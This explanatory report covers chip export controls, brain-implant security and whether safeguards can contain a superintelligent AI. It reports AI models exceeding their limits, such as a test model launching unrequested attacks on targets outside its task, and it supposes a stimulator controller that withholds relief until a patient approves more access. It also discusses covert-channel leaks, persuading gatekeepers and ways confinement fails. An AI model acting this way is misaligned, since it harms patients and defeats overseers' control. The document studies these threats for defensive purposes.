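If the limit is a licence check in firmware, one flaw could remove it from every chip, as a driver released by accident did for the mining limit on graphics cards. Giving each chip its own key and a sealed case would force the owner to attack them one by one, which is closer to tampering with tachographs vehicle by vehicle.

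Inspection should be easier than it is for lorries, because chips in a data centre stay in one place. Applying the tachograph rule's 3% to a fleet of 100,000 chips would mean checking 3,000 seals. If 0.1% of the chips had broken seals, randomly checking 3,000 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would still need a complete list of chips, and smuggled ones would not be on it.

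Owners can fix some flaws by updating the firmware, but the refinery controller case suggests that many will delay unless they are required to do it. Where the chip needs replacing, the tachograph figures show how long old hardware can stay in service when there is no deadline for replacing it.

The sealed case proposed for FlexHEG, like a weapon lock, is meant to make the device useless to anyone who forces it open. However, a data centre's guards work for the company being restricted, so they may not protect the limit as a weapon's guards do. The case might therefore have to resist the chip's owner for years, not just delay a thief for a few hours.

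The mining limiter is also an imperfect guide to limits on AI. Ethereum mining was one known calculation, so NVIDIA could program a card to recognise it. AI developers can change their software, which would make a forbidden use harder to identify. However, NVIDIA's limiter had no inspectors and no law behind it, and the company was selling other products to the same miners. The limiter's failure is good evidence against relying on an uninspected software limit, but much weaker evidence against a limit with separate keys, sealed hardware and regular checks.

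## What changes if the adversary is the AI system itself?

A lorry driver who wants to cheat a tachograph has to find someone who knows how and pay them to work on each vehicle. A capable AI model could look for flaws itself, run many copies of the search at once and continue for as long as it had computing power. It might also understand a limit better than the engineers who designed it. A limit that relies on the attacker's ignorance would then give little protection, so a useful limit has to rest on something intelligence cannot change.

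### Limits that bind any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that such limits exist even for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses human intellect. It would have to obey the laws of physics, and it could not recover information that a signal does not contain or complete a calculation that needs more computing power than it has. They want engineers to use these limits as primitives, the basic building blocks of a defence. Protocols define how the primitives interact, and practices keep the protocols usable for people. In a brain stimulator, the built-in charge ceiling would be a primitive, the checks on each command would be a protocol, and a clinician's habit of closing write access after an appointment would be a practice.

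Their central claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible and sensible. They say perfect containment may never exist, and hope instead for a defence that delays the AI, forces it to use more resources and makes it easier to catch. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, an overview of the organisation's research, also leaves open what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain such a system.

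Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, and by the end it can discover new physics. Alice and Bob add a defence at each stage. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals escape, and adopt post-quantum encryption. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a string of truly random bits that is as long as the message and that they use only once:

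encrypted message = message ⊕ pad

The symbol ⊕ means that a message bit flips wherever the pad has a 1. For any message of the same length, some pad would produce the encrypted text AIvan sees. If the message was "set the current to 2.6 mA", other pads would decrypt the same text to "2.2" or "2.4", and AIvan couldn't tell which was right. More computing power doesn't help, because AIvan can learn only the message's length from the encrypted text.

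A one-time pad would be practical for short commands to an implant but not for its raw recordings. Five commands a day of 100 bytes each, over 15 years, would use less than 3 megabytes of pad, which a hospital could load before surgery. A raw recording at 46 million bits a second would use about 500 gigabytes a day, far too much to store in advance. The pad hides a message but doesn't prove who sent it, so the implant would also need a one-time authentication code. With a 64-bit code, a forger who lacked the key would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing correctly.

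The example fits a brain implant poorly in one respect. AIvan is an outsider, but a model that tunes a stimulator has permission to send commands, which puts it in Bob's position. The physical limits that matter against an authorised model are those on what a command can make the implant do.

### Do the familiar defences hold?

Most of Alice and Bob's defences are already in use, and some have failed against people. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. Someone inside a shielded room can defeat the shielding by agreeing to help the attacker, and even the best encryption fails if a person can be talked into handing over the key. Human attackers have managed all this, so it would be unwise to assume that the same defences would stop a superintelligence.

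However, these failures were mostly in how people used the systems. Stuxnet crossed the air gap on equipment that people carried, not through a signal that physics should have blocked. Such examples don't refute the hypothesis, but they make it less useful, because a system built on an unbreakable primitive can still fail wherever people operate it. Security engineers would also need time, perhaps years, to test and repair each defence, and they might not have that long if an AI's abilities grew quickly.

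Protecting the target has one large advantage over confining the AI at its source, which is that it still works after a criminal steals a copy or a company releases the model publicly. A charge ceiling on a stimulator, for example, protects it against every copy. The difficulty is that power stations, water supplies, laboratories and weapons would all need protection, and an attacker could choose the weakest. In a separate paper, Vermeer found that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI reliably once it has spread around the world. A single implant is much easier to protect because it has one maker and a short list of things it must never do.

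The limits of computation offer less reassurance about an AI adversary than they appear to. Complexity theory, which studies how much computing power problems require, has shown that many problems become enormously harder as they grow. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that these results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem exactly. An attacker may need to solve only one case, or to find only a rough answer. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate rewards, so an AI could be far more effective than people without solving any intractable problem.

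Encryption also relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary, explains that public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open network, needs mathematical operations with a very particular structure. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that had passed early rounds of NIST's evaluation. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a method that had survived for nearly 50 years. Their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold.

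According to the commentary, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has also found new attacks on a post-quantum method that NIST was evaluating and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. In symmetric encryption, both sides start with the same secret key. Breaking a simplified version doesn't break AES itself, and most cryptographers expect symmetric encryption to last because there are so many ways to scramble data thoroughly.

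An implant can readily use the sturdier kind because the patient's clinic can load a shared secret key before surgery, much as a phone company puts one in a SIM card. The two sides then don't have to agree on a key over the air. Digital signatures for software updates would probably survive the loss of public-key encryption too. But somebody must store the shared keys for as long as the patient has the implant. AI Frontiers suggests dividing such keys among five providers so that any three can reconstruct them and no single one can read the messages. NIST expects a new algorithm to take 10 to 20 years to come into general use, about as long as an implant lasts, so a maker can't count on replacing a broken method in time.

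### Predicting harm and capping it

A different argument for pessimism comes from the theory of what computers can calculate at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, prove that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. They build on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem: no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run for ever. Their proof has four steps:

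1. Suppose there were a checker that could take any program and any input and always say correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore does harm if T stops, and otherwise does none.
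4. Ask the checker about the new program. Its answer reveals whether T stops, for any T, which Turing showed to be impossible. The checker therefore cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works for every program, which is much less than the title suggests. People can still settle particular cases. To show how hard prediction is, Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem, the problem of finding how much a very small program can write before it stops. They report that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved all the five-state programs and had a computer check the proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

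Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard, calling a machine containable only if the control blocks every harmful action and allows everything else. A real safety system can block any action it can't confirm is safe, which stops some harmless actions but doesn't require perfect prediction. It can also set a deadline. Nobody can always predict whether a program will ever stop, but a stimulator can easily check whether its algorithm has produced an answer within 10 milliseconds, and use the standard setting if it hasn't.

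The most important assumption for an implant, and the one Step 2 depends on, is that the program can perform at least one harmful action. If a circuit makes an action physically impossible, nobody needs to predict whether a program would attempt it. A fixed cap on charge blocks an excessive pulse whether the command comes from a superintelligence or a simple, faulty controller.

It is still necessary to predict the harm that permitted commands can do. Predicting whether a month of small changes will make a patient dependent on the model requires considering the model, the patient and everything that happens to them in that month.

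Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that engineers can prove restricted programs safe, as they have for train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence meant to tackle epidemics, poverty or climate change, since it would need powerful sensors and a general programming language. This may be right for those tasks, but adjusting one electrical current requires neither, so a maker can give the part that controls the current a much simpler program.

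*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that the theorem does not rule out practical work on AI safety. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid the theorem altogether. It accepts that nobody can check an arbitrary finished model, but argues that developers could assemble a model from operations they have already proved safe and require it to stop after a finite time. However, this approach needs a precise definition of safe behaviour, and today's large models are trained, not assembled from proven parts.

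### Leaks from a confined program

A speech decoder could leak a patient's recordings even if the hospital runs it on a locked-down computer and forbids it to send them anywhere. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this risk for customers who run somebody else's program on their private data. A leak is worse than a wrong answer in one way, because it generally leaves no evidence.

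Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups: a program may write to storage that another program can read, hide information in a legitimate output such as the bill for its services, or use a covert channel, which is a feature of the system that nobody intended for communication. For instance, a program affects how busy a computer is, which another program on the same machine can detect. The signal may be faint and noisy, but with suitable coding it can carry information reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

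Readers sometimes take this as proof that confinement is impossible, but Lampson was arguing the opposite. He proposed rules that would be sufficient to prevent leaks:

- The confined program keeps no memory from one use to the next.
- Any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well.
- The customer decides in advance what goes into every legitimate output and covert channel, including the bill and the load on the machine.
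- The trusted system software enforces those decisions, even if it has to slow the program down.

The weak point is that someone must first identify every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could do so rigorously in even a moderately complex system. He therefore mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to cap its rate.

That cap on the leak rate protects an archive of brain recordings much better than a short secret. At one bit a second, a program would need about 533 days to leak one second of raw recording from HALO, the research processor, but only 14 seconds to leak the 14 bits of a four-digit PIN.

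A stimulator's settings can carry information in the same way as the bill. If a model may choose among six levels of current, each choice conveys at most 2.6 bits to anyone who can read the log. Allowing fewer levels or fewer commands reduces the amount. Leaking also requires a person or another program to receive the information, and the model's operator can't do so without access to the log. The result doesn't show whether a confined program can take control of other machines.

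### What AI systems could do in 2026

Tests give some idea of how close current systems are to the theoretical limit. In September 2026, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported results from the UK's AI Security Institute for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests used a fully simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

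If runs were independent, Astra would have an 82% chance of at least one such attack in five runs, compared with 28% for Sol. A defender can't rely on a model usually failing when the operator runs it thousands of times a day. However, the test lacked the usual safeguards and its simulated targets did not include a medical implant, so these figures don't measure how often a deployed model would attack one.

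Nor is the evidence limited to simulations, since AI agents exceeded their authorised limits on real systems in 2026.

Skill at breaking into computers helps an AI less against a stimulator with good physical limits, but it helps a great deal against the clinic's login, the phone and the maker's update server, each of which can change what the implant accepts. An AI that can't break into these may still be able to persuade someone who has access to them.

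The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, AI Security Institute and Oxford) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading someone to donate is easier than persuading them to break a security rule, and people who know that a model may try to manipulate them could be more resistant. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming that a sensible person will see through the attempt.

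Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion as an uncertain method of attack, because it may fail and the person may report it. They suggest requiring several people to act together. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of persuading any one person. If three people must agree and decide independently, its chance falls to 2.7%. But if it can try 100 times, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If one failed attempt in five leads somebody to switch the model off, its chance of ever succeeding drops to about 12%, however often it tries. Reporting failed attempts is therefore at least as important as requiring another person to agree.

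Three clinicians who work together, trust the same model and read the same summary of a case may not judge it independently, and are likely to make the same mistake. There is a loose precedent in the informal experiments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He won some games and lost others. He did not publish the conversations, so we can learn little from them except that a gatekeeper's resolve can fail.

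### The person who approves the access

With most machines, the people who approve an AI's access are separate from the machine. A patient with a brain implant approves access to their own brain, and the AI may already be influencing that brain when the patient decides whether to grant more access. This weakens even the requirement that patient and clinician both sign a change, because the patient is the person the AI can affect most.

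An AI system can influence a patient through conversation, stimulation or dependence, and the evidence for each is different. The persuasion study covers conversation, which needs no implant. But a model that talks with a patient every day for years would have far more information about them than a canvasser has about a stranger.

Stimulation can change mood and decisions. In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues reported that a woman with Parkinson's disease became deeply depressed within seconds when doctors stimulated one contact, and recovered within about 90 seconds after they switched it off. Frank and colleagues found in 2007 that patients whose deep brain stimulators were on chose faster when the options were close and slowing down would have been better. In 2021, Scangos and colleagues described an implant that detected a pattern of brain activity linked to one patient's severe depression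 and stimulated another region in response. The patient's mood improved rapidly, and the improvement lasted.

These effects change mood and the way people decide, but they are far from making someone choose a particular product or approve a particular request.

| Form of influence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Stimulation moves a hand | Demonstrated in patients |
| Stimulation suddenly lowers mood, or relieves depression | Demonstrated in individual patients |
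| Stimulation makes people decide too quickly | Demonstrated in a laboratory task |
| Conversation with an AI changes what people do | Demonstrated, including with real money |
| An AI uses stimulation to steer a person to a chosen decision | Conjecture |
| An AI learns to reward a patient for approving more access | Conjecture |

The conjectures deserve attention because what they describe would not require precise control of thought. A controller that withheld relief, as described earlier, could teach the patient to approve its requests without the patient or the engineers knowing. Even just making the patient decide hastily would make approval easier to obtain.

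Dependence is the most ordinary of the three. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of seizures. When the company behind it collapsed and surgeons removed it, she said it was like "taking away a part of me". A patient who feels this way is hardly free to refuse an update if refusing means losing the service.

If a model assembles sentences or drafts replies for a patient who speaks through an implant, it could also answer "yes" to a request for new permissions, and the record would show that the patient had agreed. Such patients should approve new permissions by a route that the model does not control, such as eye movements or a simple decoder with fixed software.

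A clinic could also wait to discuss new permissions until the stimulator has run on its standard settings for some hours or days, long enough for the effects of the adaptive settings to fade. The model should not be able to start the discussion or write the explanation the patient reads. Patients could state before surgery which permissions they would never want to grant, although they would need a way to change their minds later. None of this has been tested as a defence against an AI, and a return to standard settings could be unpleasant for someone with severe symptoms.

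### A model with duties to its user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose building fiduciary duties, like those of a lawyer or doctor, into the AI itself. The law places these duties on people who hold power over others and whose work those others can't easily check. BCI users are in a similar position because they can see a typing error on a screen but not how a model interpreted their brain signals. The model may act within milliseconds, and it may use signals they aren't conscious of.

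The proposal sets out three duties. Loyalty would forbid the model from putting its maker's profit above the user's welfare and require it to disclose conflicts of interest. Care would require competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's own choices. Confidentiality would limit what brain data the model reveals and to whom. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want developers to enforce these duties through training and a guardian model that would govern how the system uses brain signals. Outside laws and oversight bodies would support these measures.

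Their example is a paralysed person who moves a robotic arm. The brain starts preparing a movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it, and a system built only for speed might move the arm then. When the system detects this preparation, the guardian would let it become more responsive, but would not let it move the arm until the person consciously intends the movement. The guardian would also periodically compare the system's predictions with what the person does, and recalibrate the system if the two diverge.

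The rule about the arm is sensible and fairly concrete. Engineers could test it by counting how often the arm moves when a user prepares a movement and then decides against it. Comparing predictions with behaviour is less reliable protection against manipulation. If a model had changed what the user wanted, the user's behaviour would match the model's predictions, and the guardian would detect no problem.

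The guardian is also another AI model. If it shares training data or a maker with the model it supervises, the two may have the same blind spots, and a company that profits from the main model would have little reason to make the guardian strict. The guardian needs access to the brain signals, so a second model can read the user's most private data. It also has to predict which uses of those signals will harm the user, but this problem has no general solution, and neuroscience provides few rules for it.

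These weaknesses matter less if the guardian can only take permissions away, because a mistaken or compromised guardian would then do limited damage. It could block a command or return the implant to its safe mode, but it could not send stimulation or widen the main model's access. The fixed limits would still apply, and the guardian would deal with harm they can't detect, such as a pattern in which relief always seems to follow the patient's consent.

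Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. Their warnings about models that steer users towards choices that benefit a third party are mostly about what could happen. But some consumer sleep headbands already monitor brain activity and play sounds in response, so devices outside hospitals also combine reading and influencing.

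### AI on the defenders' side

The abilities that make an AI a dangerous adversary also make it useful for finding flaws. A manufacturer can have a model attack a stimulator's software for months before the device is first implanted, then fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic's work on the post-quantum algorithm also came early enough to have this benefit, since NIST was still evaluating the algorithm and users did not yet depend on it.

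Cryptography has room for much more scrutiny. According to AI Frontiers, the field's main archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one type of post-quantum method. AI models can follow up every lead, including tedious ones that people would skip. They are also likely to improve quickly at this work, because an attack either recovers the key or fails, and developers can train models on such clear results.

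Mathematical proof may favour defenders even more, because AI could do much of the skilled work it requires. Nobody has to trust an AI that writes a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check every step. A hostile model could refuse to help or waste the engineers' time, but it could not get a false proof past a correct checker. It could do damage by helping to write the specification, for example by leaving out one way of changing the patient's limits. People therefore have to read the specification themselves. The specification for a circuit that enforces a charge ceiling could be short enough for them to do this.

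When a flaw is found determines whether the maker or an attacker gains more. Before manufacture, the maker can fix it cheaply and an attacker has no device to attack. Once the implant is in a patient, an attacker can use the flaw immediately, while a repair takes time or surgery. AI models also keep improving, so a design that withstood the best model of 2026 will be exposed to much better ones before the implant is removed.

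## Who could make the limits binding, and with what penalties?

A maker has a commercial reason to fix flaws before it sells an implant, but less reason to keep looking for them over the next 15 years. In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made this a legal duty since March 2023. It applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a Bluetooth link or a USB port as a way to connect, so almost any modern brain implant would qualify. A maker that wants to sell such a device must:

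- submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply regular updates, with urgent ones for critical flaws
- list every software component in the device, including those from other suppliers

The FDA checks the maker's documents and test results and can keep the device off the market. Once the device is on the market, the maker commits an offence if it neglects its security processes or fails to supply updates. Civil penalties can reach $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. Courts can stop sales, and a first conviction can bring up to a year in prison. A large company could easily afford the fines, so the FDA's control over sales is the stronger sanction.

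The section's duties on updates and components begin only when a company applies to sell a device, so they don't cover experimental implants such as Neuralink's. Trials of these implants still need the FDA's authorisation, and the FDA can end them. Devices already on the market in March 2023 are also outside the section until their makers seek approval for a change.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is less specific. It requires makers to protect devices against unauthorised access as far as possible and to follow the state of the art in information security. For an implant, a notified body checks the evidence. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that governments appoint and makers pay, which gives them some reason to be lenient. They can suspend or withdraw a certificate, national authorities can order a device off the market, and each country sets its own fines.

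Neither law requires a charge limit built into permanent circuitry or a separate circuit that checks every command. FDA guidance recommends authentication, authorisation, encryption and logging, but manufacturers can propose other methods.

### What an AI may write to a brain

No American or EU law appears to specifically limit an AI model's write access to a brain. The nearest equivalent is device approval. The FDA approves an adaptive algorithm as part of the stimulator, so the maker needs further approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, makers have also been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and can then update an AI model within that plan.

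A plan could set the highest current, the fastest permitted change and the tests that every new version must pass. This would come close to a legal limit on write access, but only for the maker's own model. American law lets doctors use approved devices in unapproved ways, so a clinician who enters settings suggested by a chatbot is generally not breaking the FDA's rules, although a patient who was harmed could sue.

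The EU's AI Act deals more directly with manipulation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make such manipulation easier. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a game with a brain-reading headset that secretly trains players to reveal information such as bank details. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

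The ban might cover a controller that withheld relief until a patient approved more access. The patient would be unaware of the technique, and the ban covers effects as well as objectives, so it could apply even if nobody had programmed the behaviour. But an authority would have to prove that the stimulation changed the patient's decision, and the maker would probably cite the preamble, which says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment. Authorities can use the ban to punish manipulation that somebody has detected, but it doesn't require a maker to build any limit into the device. The Act's separate duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight and cybersecurity, did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

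UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protection of mental privacy and free, informed consent, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. The recommendation is not binding, so a government that ignored it would face criticism at most, though countries may use its definitions in their own laws.

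Neural-data laws are binding but concern only read access. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have all added neural data to their privacy laws since 2024. Colorado's law covers the data only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California lets consumers restrict some uses, while Connecticut requires consent first. A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution protects brain activity and the information it yields. The country's Supreme Court enforced this protection in 2023, when it ordered Emotiv, a headset company, to delete a former senator's brain data.

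| Rule | What it covers | Binding? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Security of medical devices on sale | Yes | Refusal or loss of the right to sell, modest fines |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Security and safety of medical devices | Yes | Loss of certificate, national fines |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Harmful manipulation by AI | Yes | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| UNESCO recommendation | Neurotechnology in general | No | None |
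| Neural-data laws (four US states) | Collection and use of neural data | Yes, within the state | Fines per violation |
| General data protection law (EU) | All personal data, with stricter rules for health data | Yes | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Constitutional amendment (Chile) | Brain activity and data from it | Yes | Court orders |

### Headsets and sleep bands

The FDA generally does not enforce medical-device rules on low-risk wellness products, such as a headband marketed for relaxation, so these products need no FDA security review. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company deceives customers or treats them unfairly, but it usually does so after the fact. The state privacy laws matter most for these products, because they apply to companies that sell to consumers and largely exempt medical records and clinical trials.

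Regulators treat electrical stimulation more strictly. The FDA's guidance gives a stimulator that claims to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low-risk. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even when the equipment has no medical purpose.

A sleep headband that reads brain activity and plays sounds in response could avoid both sets of rules, because it sends no current into the head. An AI model could still use the recordings to adjust the sounds continuously. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most connected products outside the medical rules to meet basic security standards and receive updates, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. This should make the headband harder to break into, but will not limit what its own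 software plays.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The law on AI chips mostly governs where they go. American companies need a licence to export the most advanced ones to many countries, and members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chips that end up where they aren't licensed to go. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it and two other bills on chip exports.

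On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement they needed, according to people who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland. The bill had not yet passed, and its final text was not public. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. However, NVIDIA led a successful campaign to remove a different chip measure from the previous year's bill.

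Eastland's sources said that the three measures had changed very little. A detailed version is the one that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in June. It would require exporters to secure each advanced data-centre chip with a mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

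- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another organisation the department trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- a location check that measures the delay in a chip's replies to a trusted server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

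| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The department reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | It proposes detailed rules |
| 1 year | The final rules require a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years | The department completes its first assessment of possible improvements |
| Up to 4 years | It may require the improved mechanisms |

If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would start by December 2027, and improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. This would seriously weaken any scheme that relies on sampling.

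A breach of the Act would count as a breach of American export law, which carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for deliberate violations. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a penalty of that size, $252 million, on Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment.

The June text has several gaps. It does not require a way to switch off a smuggled chip, or any location check that would need new hardware. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it would cover a chip already abroad only if someone moved or transferred it again. The committee's March version required companies to report chips that failed verification, but the June version makes this optional (the rules "may" include it). The department can also waive the requirements if they help foreign competitors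 too much, although it must first give Congress a detailed justification.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese developer could rent computing power in Malaysia, and every chip there would still pass the check. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026, and one of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, also addresses it. None of these measures covers what a chip's output does, so they would not stop an American data centre from sending a harmful command to an implant.

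### Is location tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. According to Infobae's summary of the interview, Foster added that they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's recollection alone is weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass.

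Other evidence supports him on the basic technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on its H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure would buy only about 420 H100s. NVIDIA has since decided to require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

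The industry's claim is more plausible if "feasible" means reliable against owners who want to cheat. Nobody has run such a system on millions of chips whose owners might copy a key or tamper with the software. But the Act also accepts audits and signed statements, which companies already use in other fields, so doubts about location checks are a weak argument against the whole bill.

In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a valid licence. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. He now plans to propose operating licences in 2027, which each advanced chip would have to verify before connecting. The law could then be used to stop chips as well as to detect their diversion, and whoever issued the licences would gain much more power over the chips' owners.

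### More chips than inspectors can follow

Chip smuggling shows how hard it is for a small agency to enforce a rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reportedly had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2023, and Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. The typical smuggler imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabels them and sends them to China. By the time anyone investigates, the shell company may no longer exist.

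The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because successful smugglers leave few records. Indictments and journalists' investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

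Trade records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often classify goods differently, so the gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified three likely routes into China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. NVIDIA told MIT Technology Review that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. This is difficult to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, even at the low end.

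Audits can also fail. In March 2026 police arrested a co-founder of the server company Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. This might fool an inspector who counts boxes, but a dummy could not pass a location check without a genuine chip's key.

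Heavy penalties don't make up for a low chance of detection. If a smuggler makes a profit of 40% of a shipment's value and would be fined twice that value if caught, the expected penalty exceeds the profit only when the chance of being caught and made to pay is above 20%. Prison increases the penalty for individuals, but a company can't be imprisoned, and a dissolved shell company can't pay a fine.

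The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the act to require only about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention overseas inspectors, and the office expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. Automatic location checks would help ten people cover far more chips than they could through site visits, but someone would still have to investigate chips that stopped responding.

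Enforcement also depends on the company that sells the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of NVIDIA chips. Commerce Department agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist about a year later, in November 2026.

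Representative Gregory Meeks said in December that NVIDIA "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, after members of Congress had questioned the company's chief executive and top lawyer, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). NVIDIA denies neglecting the problem and says a team works on it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company has created a chief compliance officer position and will visit customers' sites after delivery.

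Export rules can change faster than the hardware that enforces them. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A location check that flagged every chip in China would wrongly flag these chips once they arrived. Any mechanism for enforcing export rules therefore has to be updated when the rules change, and somebody has to control the updates.

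### Hardware from a rival state

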